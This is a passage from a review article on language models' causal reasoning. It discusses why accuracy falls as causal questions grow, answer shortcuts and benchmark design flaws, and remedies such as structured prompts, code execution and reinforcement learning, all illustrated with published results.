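| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and varying the number of moves. It labelled the disks in random order so that the models could not recite a memorized solution. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists, and the decline matched the pattern expected from an accumulation of small random errors.

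Shojaee and colleagues had argued against a related explanation, that the collapse comes from randomness in how models choose each word. When they turned that randomness off, DeepSeek-R1 failed the eight-disk puzzle, which it had previously solved in 18.2% of attempts. But there is only one eight-disk puzzle, and a model without randomness gives essentially the same reply every time, so this result amounts to little more than a single attempt. Models can also make errors without this randomness.

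A constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves before its first mistake with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12, since the number of disks shouldn't affect how soon that mistake comes. It also doesn't explain why models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles.

Both sides agree that the models could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably carry out its steps themselves. Lawsen counts the program as evidence of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data and that carrying out steps is part of reasoning. When a model answers a causal question in words, getting the right answer depends on carrying out the steps correctly.

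#### Later models and causal questions

Later models have solved much larger versions of some of these puzzles. In the original study, models failed at Checkers Jumping with four pieces a side, which takes 24 moves. In Pushkin and Abbé's experiments, GPT-5.2 solved nearly all the puzzles with 16 pieces a side, but it was given the strategy and each move was chosen by vote. Nobody seems to have tested the strongest models of 2026 on all four original puzzles.

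How suddenly accuracy falls depends partly on how fast the work grows. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) compares puzzles in which the number of moves grows in proportion to the number of blocks (Blocks World), with the square of the number of pieces (Checkers Jumping), and exponentially with the number of disks (Tower of Hanoi). A causal chain is like Blocks World, because each extra variable adds one link. With a 1% error rate per link, going from five variables to nine would lower the chance of a faultless calculation only from 96% to 92%. Hidden yes/no factors can be like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, since each one may double the number of cases. A sudden collapse on causal questions is therefore most likely when the number of hidden factors grows, but no published test seems to have added them one at a time while keeping the rest of the question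 the same.

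## Shortcuts and features of the tests

Accumulated errors and limits on computation can explain wrong answers only if a model works through the causal question. A model can instead answer from habit, from the question's wording, or from what it has read about the world. Its score then depends heavily on how the researchers built the test, and a drop in accuracy from small questions to large ones may be weak evidence about its causal reasoning.

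### The same answer to every question

The simplest shortcut is to give the same answer every time. GPT-4o mini did this on CounterBench with standard prompting, which is why it scored 50% at every question size. Its constant score doesn't show that size makes no difference to the model, because a program that always gave one answer would score the same without reading the questions.

Other models have the same habit. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave nine open models 80 questions from CLadder, the 2023 collection of yes/no causal questions. In all 80, the right answer contradicts common sense, as in a story where smoking prevents lung cancer. They compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next word, which left no room for written reasoning. These are the results for five of the models:

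| Model | Share of "Yes" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 100% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.8% | 48.7% |

The accuracies are almost the same, although the 72-billion-parameter model nearly always said yes and the 32-billion-parameter model usually said no.

Some prompts encourage such habits by demanding "Yes" or "No" as the first word. A language model writes one token at a time and can't change earlier ones. Its answer is therefore already part of the text it is continuing when it starts to explain, and the explanation will tend to defend that answer. Even if the explanation reaches the opposite conclusion, a program that scores only the first word will miss it, so these prompts test only immediate answers. A reasoning model can avoid the problem if it is free to reason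 before its visible reply.

Clarke and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to answer in one word, which left no room for an explanation. Standard prompting allows one, but a model may still give its answer first. CausalCoT and CoIn both put the answer last, and some of their improvement in accuracy may come from that order rather than from the particular steps they prescribe.

*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) compared more than 20 models' immediate answers with their answers after reasoning. The models had to estimate probabilities in systems with two causes and a shared effect. Reasoning before answering made their answers more consistent from task to task, mostly in smaller and older models.

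### "No cause, no effect"

A more plausible shortcut is to assume that if the cause is absent, the effect is absent too. A model that uses this shortcut always answers no when asked whether the last event in a chain would happen without the first. That answer is correct for a plain chain, but it can be wrong when a rule contains NOT, or when another cause is enough to produce the effect, as in the question about Wrox.

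Suppose a chain has n links, and each link contains a NOT with probability q, independently of the others. Without the first event, the last event fails to happen exactly when the number of NOTs is even, because each pair of NOTs cancels out. The shortcut is therefore right with probability

(1 + (1 − 2q)^n) / 2

This is the same formula as for accumulated errors, with q in place of the error rate e. If q = 10% on such a test, a model that ignores the chain would show the same decline in accuracy as one that follows every link with a 10% error rate.

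CounterBench has equal numbers of yes and no answers, so a model that always says no scores 50% regardless of the number of variables. Always saying no therefore can't have caused the decline in accuracy from five variables to nine.

A model that only sometimes overlooks NOTs could become less accurate as chains get longer. Suppose that 30% of the links in a set of straight chains contain a NOT, that the answers are balanced, and that a model follows the links correctly but overlooks a fifth of the NOTs. It would score about 80% on chains of four links and 68% on chains of eight, because longer chains have more NOTs to overlook. A model that overlooked every NOT would score 50% at both lengths.

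A model might also work out the questions it finds easy and answer "no" to the rest. Splitting its scores by the correct answer would reveal this. If it solved 60% of the questions and answered "no" to the others, it would get every "no" question right but only 60% of the "yes" questions. As the questions became more complex, accuracy would fall only on the "yes" questions, whereas random errors would lower accuracy on both kinds.

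Models may be prone to this shortcut because they treat causes as more reliable than people do. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, compared four models from 2023 and 2024 with 48 people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study. Each question described two causes of one effect, such as urbanization and low interest in religion as causes of social mobility, and asked for a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers then fitted this formula to the answers:

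P(effect) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wC₁ + wC₂ + b)))

C₁ and C₂ are 1 when a cause is present and −1 when it is absent, w is the strength of the causes, and b covers everything else. For GPT-4o, the average fitted values were w = 2.49 and b = 0.77. With both causes absent, the exponent is −(−2.49 − 2.49 + 0.77) = 4.21, so the probability of the effect is about 1.5%. The same calculation gives about 6% for Claude 3 Opus and 23% for the human participants, who seem to have allowed for unmentioned causes.

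GPT-4o's strict reading is correct for CounterBench, which rules out unmentioned factors. This reading leads to mistakes only if a model also applies it to rules with NOT or with several sufficient causes, which the experiment didn't test. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) also found that many models follow causal rules more strictly than people do. Its prompts didn't specify whether to ignore unmentioned causes, so people and models may have understood the questions differently.

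### Familiar, invented and counterintuitive content

Prior knowledge can help or hurt a model's accuracy, depending on whether the story in a question agrees with it. If the story says that smoking causes tar deposits and tar deposits cause cancer, a model can answer correctly without reading it. If the story says that smoking prevents cancer, the same knowledge leads to the wrong answer. If the story uses invented words, as in "Ziklo causes Blaf", the model has no prior knowledge to use.

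On familiar content, a model's accuracy doesn't necessarily fall as a causal chain gets longer, because a model that has learned how the first and last events are related can skip the steps in between. CounterBench uses invented words, so a model has to follow the links. A decline on CounterBench therefore doesn't imply an equal decline on questions about familiar subjects.

CLadder has questions of all three kinds, and open models from 2024 did poorly on it overall. *CausalEval* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported accuracies of 55.0% for Mistral-7B and 56.8% for Gemma-2-9B. Asking for a chain of thought raised Mistral-7B's accuracy to 60.0% but slightly lowered Gemma-2-9B's, to 56.0%.

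Most of the models Ding and Zhang tested scored close to 50% on the 80 counterintuitive questions. Common sense is wrong on all of these questions, so a model that followed it would score near zero. Ding and Zhang believe that models recognize the right answer but reply with common sense. The second part of this claim is hard to reconcile with the scores, which better fit a habit of saying yes or of saying no. A version of Qwen2.5-7B not trained to follow instructions scored 48.7% on counterintuitive questions and 53.7% on familiar ones, a difference of less than one standard error with about 80 questions of each kind.

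To test the first half of the claim, Ding and Zhang trained a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the network's internal values at the end of the prompt. It identified the causal direction at least 96.9% of the time in every model. But the probe had an easier task than the models, because it only had to distinguish each question from a version with cause and effect swapped. Ding and Zhang also acknowledge that its labels partly reflect the format of the question. A probe trained on one wording averaged only 67% accuracy on four others. The network evidently contains information about which event the question presents as the cause, but that information isn't enough to answer the question.

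The answer format alone can determine whether a model seems to fail or succeed at causal questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about the same counterintuitive stories in two formats. It was right 26.3% of the time when the question was "Did c cause e?", with real events in place of the letters, and 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between option A, "c → e", and option B, "e → c".

The two formats don't test quite the same thing, since the second only requires the model to identify which event affects the other. Models can also do well in the yes/no format. On short, controlled descriptions, Qwen2.5-14B answered yes to all 48 questions with a direct causal link and no to all 96 without one. The same model scored 52.5% on CLadder's counterintuitive questions, where much of the difficulty may come from the probabilities.

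In 2026, GPT-5.5 did better on Astorga and colleagues' medical programs than on those with meaningless names. Content therefore still seemed to matter, though the two sets may also differ in difficulty. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* found that abstract names and irrelevant text changed many models' causal judgements. The judgements of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from 2025, barely changed, and using a chain of thought often made the other models' judgements more stable.

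### Do models only recite causal facts?

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models can talk about causes but cannot be causal. According to Pearl's hierarchy, a model trained only on records of what happened shouldn't in general be able to answer questions about interventions.

Language models can learn causal facts directly from text. A scientist can measure altitude and temperature in many places and infer that altitude lowers temperature, but a language model can read the same conclusion on Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues describe data that contains such facts with a "meta" causal model, whose variables are facts about another causal model. Observing these variables is enough to answer intervention questions about the other model.

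Some researchers conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They consider this nearly impossible to prove, because a proof would require tracing the facts in the training data and showing that repeating them was the best way to reduce that error.

The argument from Pearl's hierarchy doesn't apply to tests such as CounterBench, whose prompts include the causal rules. Training text is unlikely to contain the conclusions that follow from a particular set of rules about Blaf and Ziklo, so DeepSeek-V3's high score with CoIn is hard to explain as recitation of facts.

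The model probably applies general rules it has read, such as that causes can form chains, to new words. A defender of the thesis could point this out, but people also learn rules from others and apply them to new cases. If the thesis allows for this, it no longer explains why models should fail on unfamiliar causal systems.

The experiments in *Causal Parrots* don't settle whether longer causal chains are harder for language models. One set has 20 questions about causal chains, including one for each length from two variables to ten. GPT-3 got 45% right and Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, got 50%, but always answering yes would have scored 75%. Luminous got the questions with three to five variables wrong and those with six to nine right. That would be strange if longer chains were harder, but with only one question per length, it could easily be chance.

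After seeing worked examples, Luminous rose to 75%, and OPT, a model from Meta, rose from 20% to 80%. Zečević and colleagues found that with some sets of examples, each model gave the same answer almost every time. A model that always says yes gets all nine chain lengths right on this test, so it appears able to follow a chain of any length. On CounterBench, giving the same answer every time makes a model appear unable to follow even a short chain.

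GPT-4 answered all 20 questions correctly. The researchers suspect that their questions, which were already public, were in its training data. On a separate set, GPT-4 got all six questions about invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong" right, but missed two of the nine about real events. Its two wrong answers drew on outside information. When given worked examples, it got all 15 right by using only what the questions said.

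*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested for recitation more directly by asking models to choose between original sentences about causes and paraphrases of them. The models showed no preference for the originals, which is evidence against word-for-word recall, though they could still have learned the facts without memorizing the wording.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, tested whether models respond to the meaning of a question or only to its wording. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and altered them in two ways. One change affected the meaning, such as hiding the 50 in "What is 50 times 20?" The other hid a less important word and left the meaning intact. Their measure is

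share of answers that change with the meaning − share that change with the wording alone

A model that responds only to meaning would score 1, and one that changes its answers equally often whether the meaning or only the wording changes would score 0. Most models scored above 0. Closed models such as GPT relied more on meaning, while open models such as Llama were more sensitive to wording, though larger open models were less so.

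The measure counts any change of answer, even from one wrong answer to another, and the questions cover subjects such as arithmetic and common sense rather than causal systems. The results still show why sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that a model ignores meaning, since a model can respond to both. A model with a small drop in accuracy after names are changed may still be doing a good deal of real reasoning.

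### What else grows with the number of variables

Even if a model uses no shortcuts, a plot of accuracy against the number of variables can be misleading, because other features of the questions usually grow too:

- **Text length:** Each variable adds at least one sentence.
- **Path length:** On a straight chain, each variable adds a link.
- **Negations:** If a fixed share of links contain a NOT, a chain with eight links has twice as many as one with four.
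- **Direct causes:** In a graph without loops, the second variable can have only one direct cause, but the ninth can have up to eight.
- **Irrelevant variables:** A larger graph has more room for side branches that the solver has to recognize and ignore.
- **Distance in the text:** Two rules that the solver must combine may have more sentences between them.

Some tests change one of these features while keeping another fixed. Maasch and colleagues changed the path length but kept the description of the party the same, and Yang and colleagues reduced the number of direct causes of one variable without changing the average number of arrows.

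A more complete test could vary five features independently, each at two levels: 12 or 16 variables, a path of four or eight links, few or many NOTs, one or three rules with two causes, and a short or long text. Adding irrelevant sentences, such as descriptions of colours, would make questions with different numbers of variables equally long. For each rule with two causes, the question would give the second cause a value that still lets the first event affect the last.

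The number of NOTs on a path determines whether the last event matches the first. If researchers supposed in every question that the first event didn't happen, the answer to every question with one NOT would be yes. To balance the answers for each number of NOTs, they should suppose that the first event happens in half of the questions with that number and that it doesn't happen in the other half.

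Reporting accuracy for each number of NOTs also exposes the shortcut of ignoring them. A model that did so would get every question with zero or two NOTs right and every question with one or three wrong. Gradually accumulating errors would not produce this alternating pattern. Grouping the questions into "few" (say, zero or one) and "many" (two or three) would hide the pattern, because each group would mix right and wrong answers.

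Five features with two levels each give 32 combinations. With 50 questions per combination, the test would have 1,600 questions, not many more than the 1,200 in CounterBench, and each level of every feature would have 800. If accuracy is around 80%, the standard error of the difference between levels is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 800), or 2 points, so a five-point effect would be 2.5 standard errors. Testing whether one feature lowers accuracy more when another is present, such as a long path in a question with many NOTs, would take about four times as many questions for an effect of the same size.

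These calculations assume that each question has its own randomly generated graph instead of sharing a template with others. Asking each question with familiar, invented and counterintuitive variable names would also show whether prior knowledge makes the decline in accuracy on larger graphs look smaller than it is.

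## What reduces the decline

A remedy can raise a model's accuracy on causal questions of every size, or it can make accuracy fall more slowly as the questions grow. Which of the two it seems to do depends partly on how one measures the fall. Suppose a model picks the right method for half of all questions, then gets each step right 90% of the time. One remedy makes it pick the right method every time, and another halves its errors per step. For questions with numerical answers, the results would be:

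| | Four steps | Eight steps | Points lost | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 33% | 22% | 11 | 66% |
| Right method every time | 66% | 43% | 23 | 66% |
| Half the errors per step | 41% | 33% | 8 | 81% |

Picking the right method every time doubles the gap in points, even though each step is only as reliable as before. The share of accuracy that a model keeps therefore indicates better than the gap does whether its steps have improved. Yes/no scores need the correction for guessing before this share is calculated.

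### A prompt that sets out the steps

CoIn, the prompt that Chen and colleagues wrote for CounterBench, has five phases:

1. **Extraction:** The model lists the causal arrows and the values that the question states.
2. **Abduction:** It works out what the observed facts imply about the outside factors, and keeps those values fixed.
3. **Intervention:** It replaces the rules of the changed variables with constants.
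4. **Forward inference:** It looks for a variable whose causes it already knows, computes that variable, stores the value and repeats until it reaches the outcome.
5. **Back-tracking validation:** It recomputes every variable from its rule and looks for mismatches.

The middle three phases are Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals.

The prompt that Chen and colleagues print is looser than this description. Its four steps don't include a check. Abduction requires inferring values from the causal relations, but the prompt tells the model not to do this while it collects the facts. A worked example does it anyway, and its backtracking section only repeats its two calculations. The printed CoIn answer to the question about Wrox also contains no check. Much of the benefit may therefore come from writing down the rules and values one by one. The paper doesn't include scores with individual phases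 removed, which would settle this.

Whatever the reason, the gains were large. These are average accuracies over all five question types:

| Model | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 49.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.8% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 59.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.2% | 91.8% |

Two older GPT-3 models stayed at or below chance with both prompts, so a list of steps apparently helps only a model that already has some ability to carry them out. CoIn also worked outside CounterBench. On CLadder's counterfactual questions, Google's Gemini 1.5 models scored 79.0% with CoIn and 64.8% with CausalCoT.

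Scores by number of variables are available only for GPT-4o mini. Its accuracy fell by more points between five and nine variables with CoIn than with CausalCoT. After a correction for guessing, however, the model kept 56% of its five-variable accuracy at nine variables with CoIn and about a third with CausalCoT, so by this measure the decline was smaller with CoIn. But the CausalCoT share is very imprecise and could be anywhere from zero to about three quarters.

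### Letting a computer do the calculation

A computer doesn't slip during a calculation, so a model that turns a causal question into code only has to get the translation right. A short Python program is enough for the question about Wrox:

```python
def wrox(nuv):
    druk = nuv
    plog = not druk
    skrim = plog
    zimb = skrim or druk
    yurd = zimb
    return yurd
```

`wrox(False)` returns `True`, so Wrox occurs without Nuv. A model that overlooked the "not" would still write a wrong program, and a longer question has more rules to translate. If a model translates each rule correctly 99% of the time, it gets all the rules right in 95% of questions with five rules and 91% of questions with nine. Running code should reduce the decline but not eliminate it.

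Based on the CoIn errors, GPT-4o mini might have made roughly 10 errors per 100 questions instead of 20 if it had only read the relations and a program had done the rest.

CausalTool, the only tool-based method that Chen and colleagues tested, did far worse than CoIn. In CausalTool, a language model classifies the question, extracts the graph and the data, passes them to one of ten inference tools and then writes the final answer. All ten language models scored between 47% and 53% with this method, which is about chance level. GPT-4o scored 51.4%, compared with 89.4% with CoIn.

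Chen and colleagues don't explain these scores. They note that CausalTool's code was not public, so they rebuilt its counterfactual procedure from the original paper's description. The fault could lie in their version, in the original design or in how the language models used it. For example, the models may have passed on the arrows but not the rules.

GPT-4o mini got only 35.2% of the basic questions right with the solver, almost five standard errors below chance. That is too low to come from guessing, which suggests a systematic fault. Some step may have reversed the answers, or many replies may have contained no clear yes or no and so counted as wrong. A working solver with the right equations would answer every CounterBench question correctly, so the low scores are poor evidence against solvers in general.

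Astorga and colleagues provide better evidence about translation. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write Python versions of a scale that doctors use to rate strokes and of two published probability models. In one condition, it wrote the whole program at once. In the other, it added one variable at a time, and software checked the program after each addition. These are the numbers of successes in 100 attempts:

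| | All at once | One variable at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke scale | 20 | 52 |
| Asia (probability model) | 69 | 84 |
| Cancer (probability model) | 51 | 74 |

To count as a success, a program had to run and have the right causal arrows, so one with a wrong number may have counted. The stepwise method also gave the model more chances to correct mistakes, because the software rejected faulty additions and prompted the model for new ones.

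When GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B created causal systems, their success rate fell more slowly as the number of variables grew if they added variables one at a time than if they wrote the whole system at once. In the stepwise method, the model plans each addition from a summary of the system and then sees only the code it has to change, so the last step is not much harder than the first.

Running code also helps with hidden factors. Astorga and colleagues used software to find the correct answers to their own questions by trying possible values for these factors. A computer can check the roughly one million combinations of twenty yes/no factors, which are too many for a model to practically write out. The study used code to create and grade questions, so it doesn't show how accurately a model would answer them if it could write and run code itself.

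### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Unlike prompts and tools, training changes the model itself. Vashishtha and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models on programs with a hidden input and compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, the model learns to reproduce reasoning written by a stronger model, here R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In reinforcement learning, the model is not given another model's reasoning. It writes 24 answers to each question, and training makes the answers with the exact set of valid outputs more likely.

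The training programs contained only simple branches. The other programs in the test therefore show how much carried over to new structures. These are the exact-match scores of the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Programs | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple branches | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Deeper branches | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Three hidden inputs | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
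| Loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Imitation more than quadrupled accuracy on the familiar programs, but added only about five points on programs with three hidden inputs and nothing on programs with loops. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled accuracy on both of these harder types. It also carried over to the word problems with hidden costs, where imitation failed.

Vashishtha and colleagues write that imitation lowered accuracy in most cases where the structure was new, but the results in their table are more favorable. All three models improved when there were three hidden inputs, and the smallest model's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 20.7%.

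Reinforcement learning did not always beat imitation of a stronger model's reasoning. On simple branches, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 5.3% accuracy to 44.4% through imitation but only to 20.2% through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only build on correct answers that a model already produces, so imitation is more useful for a model that rarely succeeds alone.

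Loops remained very hard even after reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 8.1%, far below o4-mini's 74.4%. When o4-mini rated the written reasoning, the models trained by reinforcement learning had the highest planning ratings in every group of programs, but their execution ratings fell sharply on loops and with three hidden inputs. These models had apparently learned to reason from the output back to the hidden input, but still made mistakes in long calculations.

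### Training and the size of the question

The programs differ in too many ways to show whether training flattens the decline. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. Each of their questions describes a system of ten yes/no variables and asks for a probability. The number of variables that matter for the answer varies, and because the description always covers all ten, more of them can matter without making the text longer. They also left out questions where the intervention made no measurable difference to the answer, the kind that had distorted the CaLM curve.

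They trained three Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning. These are the scores on intervention questions, by the number of relevant variables:

| Model | | 1–2 relevant | 3–4 relevant | 5–10 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | Before | 99.9% | 91.9% | 52.0% |
| | After | 100% | 99.4% | 85.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | Before | 61.5% | 52.0% | 16.1% |
| | After | 99.9% | 91.6% | 58.6% |
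| 3 billion parameters | Before | 24.3% | 10.4% | 3.7% |
| | After | 89.8% | 8.6% | 5.2% |

Training reduced the largest model's decline from 48 points to 14. The 7-billion-parameter model still lost 41 points, almost as many as before, but it kept 59% of its accuracy instead of 26%. The smallest model improved only on the easiest questions, where it can often read the answer straight from the probabilities in the prompt, so its decline became much steeper.

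The written reasoning suggests why. To find the probability of one variable, a solver has to add up the possibilities for the others. Take a chain of ten yes/no variables, where the solver wants the probability of the last. The brute-force method lists every combination of the first nine, which makes 2^9 = 512 products of ten numbers each. The incremental method goes along the chain one link at a time:

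P(V_{k+1} = 1) = P(V_{k+1} = 1 | V_k = 1) × P(V_k = 1) + P(V_{k+1} = 1 | V_k = 0) × P(V_k = 0)

The incremental method takes two products per link, or 18 for the whole chain. Each extra variable doubles the work of the brute-force method but adds only two products to the incremental one.

After training, the two larger models used the incremental method more often, especially when many variables were relevant. They also made fewer errors of principle, such as treating an intervention as an observation. The smallest model had rarely succeeded with either method, and training led it to state an answer without calculating. Lu and colleagues used o4-mini to classify the methods in 80 replies per kind of question. One researcher checked 40 of the classifications and agreed with 37.

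Training on one kind of question also improved accuracy on another. When the largest model trained only on questions about observations, it scored 85.9% on the intervention questions with the most relevant variables, the same as when it trained on intervention questions. Questions about observations were harder in this test because the solver has to reason backwards from the observed variable. Training on them raised the largest model's accuracy from 22.7% to 43.3% on those with seven to ten relevant variables.

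Accuracy on counterfactual questions hardly improved, rising from 11.0% to 16.4% for the largest model. A standard method for answering them is to draw two copies of the system, one for the actual case and one for the altered case, and connect both to the same outside factors. Lu and colleagues found no sign of this method in the replies they read, before or after training. Explaining it in the prompt barely changed accuracy. As with the smallest model and long calculations, there were too few successful answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

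The study also included supervised training on 8,000 examples that gave answers without reasoning, so the models learned to answer immediately. The largest of these models scored 22.1% on intervention questions with five to ten relevant variables. Without this training, the same model scored 52.0% when it could reason in writing, so written reasoning helped more than the training did on these larger questions.

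### Learning from one's own correct answers

Astorga and colleagues used a method between imitation and reinforcement learning. The model attempted many questions, software discarded the wrong attempts, and the model trained on the correct reasoning that remained. They trained it on systems with two, four, six and eight variables and tested it on systems with one to ten.

Training on systems that GPT-5 had written slowed the decline in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on counterfactual questions but did not stop it. Before training, the model answered 86% of questions correctly with one variable, 43% with three, 20% with five and 3% with ten, losing an average of 31% of its remaining accuracy with each added variable. After training, it answered 95% correctly with one variable and 9% with ten, an average loss of 23% per added variable. A correct answer had to give the value of every variable, so accuracy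 would fall as variables were added even if each were equally easy.

Whether training reduced the decline in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, also depends on the measure. The model was trained on systems with meaningless names, presented first as code and then as text, and tested on medical systems described in text. Before training, its accuracy fell from 31% with one variable to 2% with ten. After training, it fell from 50% to about 21%. The decline in percentage points was almost the same, but the model kept about 41% of its one-variable accuracy instead of 6%.

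Training worked best when the model worked up through the four sizes and produced new solutions at each stage. Training only on two variables or only on eight worked less well, although every version used the same number of questions. More questions also helped in a test based on the stroke scale, where a model trained on 8,000 outperformed one trained on 400, and its lead grew with the size of the system.

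The model that writes the training systems doesn't need to be stronger than the one that learns from them. Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much from training on systems it wrote itself as from training on those GPT-5 wrote. Software computed the correct answers in both cases, so Qwen2.5-7B wasn't trained on its own wrong answers.

### What newer models still get wrong

The newest models that Chen and colleagues tested with CoIn are from 2024. Reasoning models may already write out rules and values unprompted, so CoIn's gains may not carry over to them. Long reasoning can have a large effect by itself, as o1's results on the candy party task suggest, but even 2026 models did no better than chance on CounterBench when they had to answer in one word.

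GPT-5.5 is the newest model in the study by Astorga and colleagues. The paper gives its average over systems of one to ten variables, which doesn't show how fast its accuracy fell, but it does separate the two kinds of question:

| | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, meaningless names | 45.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.5, medical topics | 61.3% | 60.4% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-3B, meaningless names | 34.9% | 43.5% |
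| Trained Qwen2.5-3B, medical topics | 30.8% | 31.3% |

GPT-5.5's scores on interventions and counterfactuals are statistically indistinguishable, with 3,000 questions in each cell. Abduction seems to have added almost no difficulty, whereas Vashishtha and colleagues found large drops in models from 2025. The difference may be due as much to the more lenient scoring of counterfactuals here as to the model.

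GPT-5.5 may also be capable of more than these scores suggest, because the comparison doesn't control for differences in the models' settings. The trained 3-billion-parameter model almost matched it on counterfactuals with meaningless names, which resembled its training questions, but scored only about half as high on medical ones.
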